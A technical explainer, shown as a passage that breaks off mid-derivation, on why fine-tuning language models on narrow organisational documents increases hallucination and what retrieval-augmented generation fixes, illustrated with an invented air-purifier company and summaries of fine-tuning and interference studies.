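# Why language models hallucinate more after fine-tuning on narrow documents, and what retrieval does and does not fix

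## Two ways to give a model an organisation's documents, and five ways its answers go wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use such models to answer questions from staff and customers, but the models need material their developers never had, such as internal policies and product manuals. An organisation can supply this material in two ways. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the documents. Or it can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model unchanged and has a search program look up relevant passages for each question. With either method, the model sometimes hallucinates, which means it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact.

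RAG is the more common choice, and *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard approach for information missing from a model's training. This is partly because fine-tuning requires access to the model's internal numbers, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the owners of closed models do not release them. Some owners sell fine-tuning as a service instead, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Mistral AI still offers firms models trained on their own documentation through *Mistral Forge*, and lists Ericsson and ASML among its partners.

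### An invented company

Tarnholt does not exist. Suppose it makes air purifiers and sells them across Europe, online to households and by contract to hospitals and schools. Three of its documents deal with refunds:

- The policy of January 2022 gives customers 60 days to return a purifier.
- The policy of January 2025 replaces it and gives 30 days.
- A separate memo gives 90 days to hospitals in the Nordic countries, and to nobody else.

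Each policy covers orders placed while it is in force, so an order from December 2024 still comes with 60 days. All three files are in the same folder, and nobody has marked the 2022 policy as replaced.

Real archives are often in this state. Sun and colleagues built a test collection of about 500,000 documents for a fictional technology firm and added misfiled documents and near-duplicates with changed facts to make it realistic. Some of their test questions have no answer in the collection.

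A wrong refund answer has also cost a real company money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot's reply allowed claims up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, so the case is a parallel and not evidence about language models.

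### How facts get into the weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and at each position changes the weights slightly, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The model as it stands after pre-training and before any fine-tuning is the base model.

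A model picks up facts in this process without anyone entering them one by one. Many texts continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris", so weights that favour "Paris" there give a lower total loss. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes a model's knowledge as statistical associations between tokens, and describes answering a factual question in terms of $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$.

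There is some evidence about where in the model these associations sit. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which then processes every position separately. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier research as placing factual associations in the feed-forward parts, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the storage there as a mapping from keys to values. In simplified form, a feed-forward part computes

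$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot h)\,v_i .$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position, and $f$ is a fixed function that is large when its input is large. The more closely $h$ matches a key $k_i$, the more of the value $v_i$ the layer adds to its output. If $h$ represents France and the idea of a capital, the matching values push the model towards "Paris". Two subjects with similar representations match many of the same keys, so a change that training makes for one can affect the other, unlike in a database, where each record has its own row. Interference is damage to a stored fact caused by learning a new fact about a subject with a similar representation.

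Parametric knowledge, or knowledge in the weights, is whatever a model can answer without being given a document. Researchers test it with closed-book questions, which come without supporting text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) consider a model to know an answer if it generates that answer when asked. To classify a fact, they ask the base model the question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collect one answer generated by always choosing the most likely token and 16 generated with some randomness. If none of the 170 answers is correct, they classify the fact as unknown. The test is practical but a little crude, since a model might hold some trace of a fact that none of those prompts brings out.

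### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on example prompts paired with the responses they want, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes. Tarnholt would first turn its policies into such pairs, for instance "How long do I have to return a purifier?" with the answer "30 days". Training then minimises the same kind of sum as before, usually counting only the answer's tokens. Each step adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable.

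Those weights also store what the model learned in pre-training. The sum has no term for facts outside the training examples, so training on new facts can make the model less accurate about facts it had already learned.

The model also no longer has access to the document once training ends. A model trained on the 2025 policy gives "30" a higher probability after certain questions, but it has no page to cite. The policy's date and the customers it covers affect the weights only if the training examples include them.

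Developers also fine-tune for reasons other than teaching a model facts. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* recommends changing the model when its format, tone or reasoning is inconsistent, and adding material to the prompt when the model lacks information or has outdated information. An organisation can do both. The guide compares changing the model to attending class for six months before an exam, and adding material to the prompt to sitting the exam with the textbook on the desk.

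### What happens in a RAG pipeline

Lewis and colleagues introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Their version, which is still the easiest to follow, searches once per question and then answers. An organisation carries out steps 1 and 2 in advance, and the system repeats the remaining steps for every question.

1. **Split the documents.** A program converts the files to plain text and cuts them into passages, or chunks. The simplest way is to cut after a fixed number of tokens, with some overlap, but Tang and colleagues note that this severs text in the middle of a thought. If a cut separates the heading "Nordic hospitals" from the sentence "Customers may return goods within 90 days", the second passage looks like a general rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at the ends of sentences or sections, and keeping headings and dates alongside each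 passage.
2. **Index the passages.** A keyword index records which words each passage contains, which helps with product codes and names. A second index holds embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It lets "send it back" find a passage about returns.
3. **Search.** The system computes an embedding of the question, compares it with those of the passages and keeps the closest, say the top fifty. Many systems run a keyword search as well and merge the two rankings. Passages that lie close together tend to come up together, as Kim et al. (2026) explain in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*. Tarnholt's two policies differ in little more than a date and a number, so a question about refunds will probably bring up both.
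4. **Re-rank.** Similarity between embeddings is only a rough guide to relevance, partly because the system computed the passage's embedding before anyone had asked the question. A more accurate model therefore scores the shortlist again, often by processing the question and the passage together. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes why this takes two stages: the better model is too expensive to run on everything, so a fast search narrows the field for it.
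5. **Put the passages in the prompt.** The system pastes the best few passages next to the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them.
6. **Generate.** The model produces its answer token by token, as it would for any other prompt.

In newer systems, which Tang and colleagues call agentic, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The retrieved passages still reach it through the prompt.

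None of these six steps changes the model's weights, so an organisation can update a policy by replacing the file and indexing it again, without new training. But retrieval selects passages by their similarity to the question, which doesn't show whether a policy is still in force. Unless somebody adds a date check, it can return the 2022 policy as easily as the 2025 one. The model also keeps everything it learned in pre-training, which can conflict with the retrieved passage.

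### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the document

An answer can therefore be wrong by two standards. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term factuality hallucination for an answer that contradicts the real world, and faithfulness hallucination for one that departs from the text or instructions in the prompt. Its example of a faithfulness hallucination is a summary that says a regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article says the regulator approved it.

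An answer can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose a customer who ordered last week asks Tarnholt's system about refunds, and the search returns only the 2022 policy. The answer "60 days" would be faithful to that document but false, and a program that checks answers against the passages would approve it. The model might instead produce the correct answer, "30 days", from its weights, but the program would flag it because the retrieved policy doesn't support it.

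*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) divides factual errors into statements that conflict with known facts and statements about things that do not exist. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which a model asked for three important inventions of the 20th century listed the airplane, the automobile and the "chromoflare device".

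### Five questions, five errors

Suppose that people put the following questions to Tarnholt's system in 2026, about new orders. Ostrell, a rival firm, is as fictional as Tarnholt.

| Question | Correct answer | The model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does EU law give consumers to withdraw from an online purchase? | 14 days | 21 days | Factual forgetting |
| How long is Tarnholt's own warranty on the Tarnholt Mini? | No document mentions the product | Five years | Fabrication |
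| How long does Ostrell give for refunds? | 45 days | 30 days | Priming |
| How long does Tarnholt give for refunds? | 30 days | 60 days | Outdated fact |
| How long does a French school have to return a Tarnholt purifier? | 30 days | 90 days | Overgeneralisation |

The wrong answers are inventions as well. Later sections test whether models really make each of these errors, and why.

**Factual forgetting** is a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model answered correctly before. The legal return period is well documented. The European Union's *Returns* page gives 14 days from delivery for goods, with exceptions, such as made-to-order items, that do not apply to an ordinary purifier. In the example, the base model gave that figure and the fine-tuned model does not. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes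 forgetting from errors caused by gaps in pre-training. If the base model had never learned the right figure, the answer "21 days" would be an error of the second kind.

**Fabrication** is an invented answer to a question whose answer the model never learned. Five years is a believable warranty for a household appliance, so the error is hard to spot. An answer of two years would be half right, because the European Union's *Your rights when shopping* page sets out a minimum legal guarantee of that length for consumers, but the question was about Tarnholt's own warranty. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that the answer is not known.

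With **priming**, a newly learned word or fact spreads into unrelated answers. Thirty days is the right figure for Tarnholt, but the model gave it for Ostrell. Priming can overlap with forgetting. If the model had also answered "30 days" to the question about EU law, it would have lost a known fact and replaced it with Tarnholt's figure.

Either method can produce the **outdated fact**, since Tarnholt may have trained the model on both policies or its search may have returned the old one. An outdated document is genuine and was once correct. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) describe such documents in terms of a validity period, the dates between which a document's statement applies. The 2022 policy's period ended when the 2025 policy replaced it, but "60 days" is still the right answer for a customer who ordered in December 2024.

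**Overgeneralisation** means applying a rule to cases, people, products or places it was not meant to cover. The 90-day memo is current and accurate, so a newer version or a better date label would not help. The memo applies only to Nordic hospitals, so to answer a French school correctly, the system has to find that restriction, check it against the customer and fall back on the general policy.

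## What happens to known facts when a model is trained on unknown ones

Before fine-tuning, Tarnholt's model knew that the EU withdrawal period is 14 days. Afterwards it answered 21 days, although nothing in the company's refund policies contradicts the correct figure. Gekhman and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this kind of error. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts, then asked each copy about facts that appeared in none of the mixtures.

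### Grading what the model knows

The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family. The facts came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions built from entries in the public database Wikidata. Each question asks for one relation of one subject, such as a person's birthplace or a district's capital. The researchers trained the model on 12 relations and held out 7 others for a separate test.

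The 170 answers used to identify unknown facts also show how reliably the model recalls known ones. Gekhman and colleagues call their grading scheme SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Let $P_0$ be the fraction of correct answers among the ten generated by always picking the most likely token, and $P_+$ the fraction among the 160 generated with some randomness.

| Category | Condition | Share of the data | Example |
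|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_0 = 1$ | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_0 < 1$ | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_0 = 0$, $P_+ > 0$ | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | $P_0 = 0$, $P_+ = 0$ | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The grading program accepts only exact matches, so it could reject correct answers and understate the model's knowledge. The researchers checked 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong. After fine-tuning, models trained on each category answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, which also supports the Unknown label. Kaplan and colleagues used the same scheme when they replicated the experiment in 2026.

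### New facts go in slowly and do their damage late

Every training set contained 6,142 questions with their answers. The researchers varied the share of Unknown facts but kept the mix of relations constant. They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the whole set, by which point it reproduced every training answer. After each epoch, they measured its accuracy on a separate development set. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, and early stopping means keeping the model from that point.

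The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training set, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training. If one fine-tuned copy scores lower than another on such a test, the lower score is mostly due to getting more of the previously known facts wrong.

When half the facts in the training set were known and half unknown, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones by the time its accuracy on the development set peaked. That accuracy then fell as the model gradually learned the rest. Models trained on a larger share of unknown facts had lower test accuracy at every training length, and the difference grew as training went on.

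The researchers also trained the model on one category at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and after all 50 epochs.

| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |
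| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 |

The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% is the clearest evidence of factual forgetting in the study. It occurred on the 2,464 test questions the model had known best, which it had answered correctly with all ten prompts before fine-tuning. After the extra epochs, the model answered about 980 fewer of these correctly, and just under 200 more of the questions it had known weakly or not at all.

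These results don't show whether the lost facts are gone from the weights. Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as lost when the fine-tuned model answers wrongly, and they point out that the model may still store the answer and fail to produce it.

### The linear model, with numbers

The relation between what the model has learned and how well it does on the test is close to a straight line. Gekhman and colleagues recorded both after every epoch, for all their mixtures of known and unknown facts, and fitted this equation:

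$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model currently answers correctly. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$).

Take the set that is half known and half unknown. Suppose that at early stopping the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, which make up 45% and 5% of the whole set. These percentages are only illustrative, but they fit the pattern the researchers describe. The predicted accuracy is

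$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 \approx 39.8 .$$

At the end of training the model has learned everything, so both shares are 0.5:

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4 .$$

The predicted accuracy is 3.4 points lower for the longer run. Almost all of that drop comes from the unknown examples, because few known ones were left to learn. Measured accuracy for this mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, a drop of 4.2 points. The equation's predictions are therefore two or three points too low for both runs, but the predicted drop is roughly right.

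The seven relations that the researchers had kept out of training showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The coefficients there are 3.2 and −3.0, and the same example loses 1.2 points. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that training on unknown facts teaches the model to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

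A fitted line can't show that the unknown facts cause the drop in accuracy, because accuracy might fall with long training whatever the model is learning. To test this, the researchers removed the unknown examples from each mixture and retrained on the rest. Accuracy after 50 epochs was then only slightly below its peak, so most of the drop late in training comes from the unknown examples.

### Stopping early, and leaving unknown facts out

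Early stopping removes most of the harm in this experiment. At the peak, a mixture with unknown facts did almost exactly as well as the same mixture without them, because the model had hardly learned the unknown facts by then. That is a problem for an organisation like Tarnholt if it is fine-tuning to teach the model "30 days", since a model that stops there may well not have learned it.

The choice of development set also affects when training stops. Gekhman and colleagues stopped when accuracy peaked on questions that were separate from the training facts. A company would more naturally test on its own material and keep training until the model gets the refund policy right. The test score would then keep rising while the model lost other facts.

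Filtering out the unknown examples before training protected accuracy even over 50 epochs. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models also made sure that their fine-tuning examples matched what the models had learned in pre-training. Filtering is no use for teaching a model new facts, because it deletes them. It suits an organisation that wants a consistent tone or format but whose example answers contain details unfamiliar to the model.

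In real training data, those details are part of long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) filtered such answers claim by claim. A stronger model split each training answer into single claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if the base model gave an answer that agreed with it on at least two questions and one that contradicted it on no more than two. The stronger model then rewrote the training answer without the unknown claims.

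Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B on versions of the same answers in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known to the model. They then prompted each fine-tuned model to write biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in training | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
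| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Filtering made the answers more reliable, but the model also refused 214 of the 500 requests and gave far fewer correct facts overall. Part of the improvement therefore comes from refusing to answer questions about obscure people. In a second test, on 500 varied subjects, 84.7% of claims were supported with full filtering, compared with about 79% for the other two versions. Neither test shows the steady decline that Gekhman's line would predict, since the model trained on half unknown material did about as badly as the one trained on all unknown material. The comparison is imperfect because the answers from the fully filtered version also contained more claims each.

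Nor is training on familiar facts entirely safe. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts, the category that had worked best for Gekhman and colleagues. They used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that many organisations choose. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) gives the formula

$$W = W_0 + BA ,$$

where $W_0$ is one of the model's original tables of weights and $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller tables. Training changes only $B$ and $A$.

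Qwen2-7B started with 34,426 HighlyKnown facts, and 3,192 of them (9%) dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown after training. Repeating the grading without any training moved no facts that far, so chance does not explain the drop. LLaMA3-8B lost about 1%. Both models gained many more HighlyKnown facts than they lost, and Qwen2-7B ended with 49,959. Li and colleagues then added a second round of training that included a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts as revision. This second round raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the facts that were originally HighlyKnown from 85.0% to 86.9%.

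Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions in the half-and-half mixture but replacing their answers with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% after ordinary training, but wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%. Longer training barely changed the result. Like filtering, this method does not teach the model the new facts.

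### When a whole type of fact is new

Gekhman and colleagues spread unknown facts evenly across their relations, so a model trained on unfamiliar birthplaces was usually trained on familiar ones too. But Tarnholt's refund periods and product codes are all new to the model, and the training set may contain no familiar examples of the same kind.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this situation with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They first continued the pre-training of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on short biographies of 2,000 of these people so that it would know them. They used half of those 2,000 for the known facts in training and the other half for the test. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

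They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. In the comparison run, every fact was known. In each of four other runs, they replaced all the facts for a different attribute with unknown ones and left the other three attributes unchanged. When the birth years were unknown, accuracy on birth years the model had already learned fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. The other attributes showed the same pattern, and on average, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half.

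Accuracy on the three attributes that stayed familiar never fell by more than about 3 points. That may understate how far the damage spreads, because the model was still being trained on them. On real questions from EntityQuestions, which were not part of this training, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. The paper's summary gives the average loss as 9% of the original accuracy, but its detailed figures imply nearly 18%.

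Dang and colleagues also varied the number of new facts within one attribute. In one set of runs, they kept the attribute's other training facts, which were familiar to the model, and accuracy at first declined only slowly. In the other set, they removed the familiar facts, so everything the model saw about that attribute was new. Accuracy then fell much faster for the same number of new facts, and accuracy on the real questions dropped sharply after only a few. The second set also had fewer training examples, which could account for some of the gap. Even so, the result is a problem for filtering, because a filter that misses a few unknown facts can do real harm if they are the only examples of their type.

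These numbers may overstate how easily a model loses known facts, because the people are invented and the model had learned about them only shortly before. It may be less likely to lose facts it had met throughout pre-training. Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts from EntityQuestions, and the affected relation still lost 37% of its accuracy, which is less than with the invented people. Larger models did no better with the invented people, as the affected attribute lost 81% in an 8-billion-parameter model and 74% in a 32-billion-parameter one after a single epoch at a lower learning rate.

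Early stopping also looks less dependable given Dang's result, where a single epoch halved the small model's accuracy on the affected attribute. In Gekhman's experiment, a model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping, after several epochs. The studies also use different models and data, so how they group the new facts may not fully explain the difference in results. But even a short run on a company's narrow set of documents may still do harm.

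Moving the new facts into continued pre-training, where the model trains on plain text, doesn't avoid the problem either. Dang and colleagues joined the same questions and answers into running text and trained on that. With few updates to the weights, accuracy on known birth years fell only from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, it fell from 81.7% to 13.0%.

For Tarnholt, the facts most at risk would be public facts that resemble its own, such as the 14-day withdrawal period in EU law or the return periods of well-known shops. Customers are quite likely to ask about these.

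### Ending the training with familiar facts

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called KnownPatch, which keeps the unknown facts but ends training with a small set of facts the model already knew. To use it, an organisation only has to find some facts that the model clearly knows, which is much easier than sorting its whole training set.

The researchers tested KnownPatch on training sets in which the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples were known and all earlier ones were unknown. They compared the resulting models with one trained on the same kind of data in random order and one trained only on known facts. Placing 5% known examples at the end recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. With 20%, the model came very close to the one trained only on known facts, and it did slightly better on the real questions. KnownPatch also helped when the known examples at the end left out one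 of the four attributes, which suggests that the known facts needn't match the unknown ones exactly.

The paper offers a partial explanation based on how much the model attends to each earlier token. When the model began an answer about one of the invented people, it normally attended considerably to the person's name. After training on new facts, it attended to the name less, and accuracy fell too. A model that attends less to the name relies more on the wording of the question, which is the same for every person. KnownPatch restored much of the attention to names. The correlation between attention and accuracy does not establish that the loss of attention causes the errors.

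The weakness of these tests for an organisation is that they measure how well the model keeps its old facts, but not how many of the new facts survive the final stage of training. If Tarnholt ended training with a few hundred facts about public consumer law, the model might recover the 14-day figure but become less reliable on the 30-day one, so Tarnholt would have to measure both.

### What tests of real domain fine-tuning measured

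In some studies, however, fine-tuning on specialist material made a model more accurate. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that medical fine-tuning generally improves scores on medical tests, including those on anatomy, genetics and clinical knowledge, and makes the generated text more factually consistent. This doesn't contradict Gekhman's result. Much of medicine is in a model's pre-training data, so many of the training examples are probably facts the model half knows, the kind that helped most in Gekhman's experiment.

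An average score can also rise while the model loses individual facts. In Li's experiment, Qwen2-7B gained about 15,500 HighlyKnown facts overall but lost more than 3,000 others. The medical tests cover only medicine, so they don't measure changes in the model's knowledge of other subjects.

*KaFT* (2025) more directly reports a reduction in hallucination. Its method reduces the influence of training examples that conflict with what the model already knows, and it raised the average score on a hallucination test by up to 5.69% over the base models. In that test, the model judges whether a piece of text contains hallucinated content. A model could get better at this and still forget the EU return period.

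Results in the other direction also have problems. *MedVH* tested models that read both medical images and text, and found that those fine-tuned on small medical datasets hallucinated more than general-purpose ones, although they did better on standard medical tasks. But medical and general models usually differ in more than their fine-tuning. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but notes that this doesn't show medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability.

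The closest parallel to Tarnholt is a case study of one company's product documentation. S. Porwal and colleagues (*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on 1,260 questions and answers about software from Lamini, an AI company. GPT-4 judged about 82% of the model's answers to the dataset's test questions correct, although nearly half of those correct answers contained extra details. However, the test questions were very similar to the training questions.

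Porwal and colleagues then checked whether the model had learned what 39 of Lamini's functions and settings do. It correctly described 20 of the 23 whose names suggest their purpose, such as "cancel_job", but only 3 of the 16 with less helpful names, such as "test_cache". For each item it had described correctly, they set out a task and asked which function to use. The model named the right one for 9 of the 20 with suggestive names and for none of the other 3. When they offered those 9 again alongside similar invented names, it chose correctly once. It seems to have been guessing from the names most of the time. It couldn't guess a refund period this way, since nothing about the name Tarnholt suggests 30 days.

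The model also made things up. When asked whether Lamini could process audio and video, it answered yes, but according to the reference answer, Lamini was not designed to process video. It's unclear how much of this was due to fine-tuning, because Porwal and colleagues did not ask the model the same questions before fine-tuning it. They also didn't test facts from outside Lamini's documentation that the model had known earlier, so the study provides evidence of poor learning and fabrication, but no evidence about whether the model forgot anything.

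A company can run the missing test itself. Before training, Tarnholt would ask the model a few hundred questions about public facts close to its business, on consumer law and other firms' published terms, and keep the questions the model answers correctly with several different prompts. It would ask them again after every epoch, alongside the questions about its own policies. If the score on the public questions falls while the score on the policy questions rises, the model is forgetting, and Tarnholt can see how many old facts the model is losing for each new one it learns.

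## How learning a new fact damages similar stored facts

Tarnholt's own test can show that the model has lost the 14-day withdrawal period, but not why training on a refund policy would damage a fact about EU law. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the cause by repeating Gekhman's experiment on models with public weights, which let them examine how the models represented each subject as well as how they answered.

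The main model was Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained it on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 whose answers it did not know. The questions covered four relations, such as which country a place is in. They measured forgetting by the model's accuracy on a held-out set of other questions it could answer reliably before training.

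In the first epoch or two the model learned the question format, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained on the known questions alone, accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at about 85% with the unknown facts and at 95% to 97% without them. The small model's accuracy fell more on facts it knew less reliably, dropping from 64% to 43% on held-out MaybeKnown questions.

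### Three possible causes

The researchers considered three explanations, which make different predictions:

- **Learned guessing.** Every training example makes the model more likely to produce an answer, even where it has no relevant knowledge. It may pick up a habit of answering without using what it knows. The harm should then be much the same whatever the unknown facts are about.
- **Limited capacity.** A model can store only so much, so new facts may push out old ones. The harm should grow with the number of new facts and fall on all stored facts fairly evenly.
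- **Interference.** Learning a fact changes weights that the model also uses for similar subjects. The harm should fall mainly on subjects that the model represents in a similar way to the new ones.

To tell these apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. They named some places by recombining tokens from real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave the others random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country a place was in. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to a million invented facts.

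The model learned all the invented facts, whether the places had plausible names or identifiers. Training on a million facts about places with plausible names reduced its accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points, while facts about places with identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points at every training set size. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or codes made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the place's name and hardly at all on the answer.

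This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause here, since the model had room for a million extra facts. Picking one of about 200 countries takes about 8 bits, so a million such facts need roughly 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the capacity of modern models as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 3 billion bits for this model.

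Capacity matters when a model is nearly full. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, then continued training it in Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, whereas a model with far less pre-training could improve without that loss. Small models that have already seen enormous amounts of text may therefore also forget because they lack spare capacity.

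The identifiers are weaker evidence against learned guessing, because the model could have learned to guess only when a name starts with "Loc_". They do rule out a general habit of guessing, since the model learned to answer a million unfamiliar questions and still answered the old ones.

A graded test fills part of this gap. The researchers replaced one or two tokens in each name-like name with tokens from identifiers, and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. Before training, they had used cosine similarity to measure how similar the model's representations of these names were to its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

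| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more a new name initially resembled a real city, the more the model forgot. A guessing habit that spreads gradually to similar names could produce the same pattern, so the most useful evidence against that explanation comes from the model's internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much training shifted a middle layer's representations of real places that were not in the training set. Training on identifiers shifted them by about 5% and then no further, which the researchers attribute to learning the question format. Training on name-like places shifted them by about 11%. Learning about places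 such as Bergadena had changed how the model represented real towns, as interference predicts.

### How one update reaches another fact

To explain why similarity matters, the researchers use an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of how a network might store facts. They take it from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, in which Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that the number of facts such a memory can hold is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the construction to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1972.

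Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer $y$ has a list of its own, $u_y$. The memory is a grid of numbers,

$$W=\sum_x u_{a(x)}\,k_x^{\top},$$

where $a(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$. Each term $u\,k^{\top}$ is itself a grid, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $u$ times the $j$-th number of $k$. This is the feed-forward formula from earlier, $\sum_i f(k_i\cdot h)\,v_i$, in the simplest case, where $f$ returns its input unchanged.

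**Retrieval.** To answer a question about subject $h$, the memory computes a score for each answer and picks the highest:

$$s_y(h)=u_y\cdot Wk_h=\sum_x (u_y\cdot u_{a(x)})\,(k_x\cdot k_h).$$

On the right-hand side, every stored fact contributes to the answer to every question, in proportion to the overlap $k_x\cdot k_h$ between its key and the question's key. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats the contributions of all facts other than the one asked about as noise. Retrieval works as long as the right answer's contribution is larger than this noise.

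**Training.** The model converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_y=e^{s_y}/\sum_z e^{s_z}$. Training on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, minimises $-\log p_a$. The derivative of this loss is $p_a-1$ with respect to the score of the right answer, and $p_y$ with respect to the score of any other answer $y$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$, the number that sets the step size, therefore adds

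$$\Delta W=\eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_j^{\top},\qquad \bar u=\sum_y p_y\,u_y .$$

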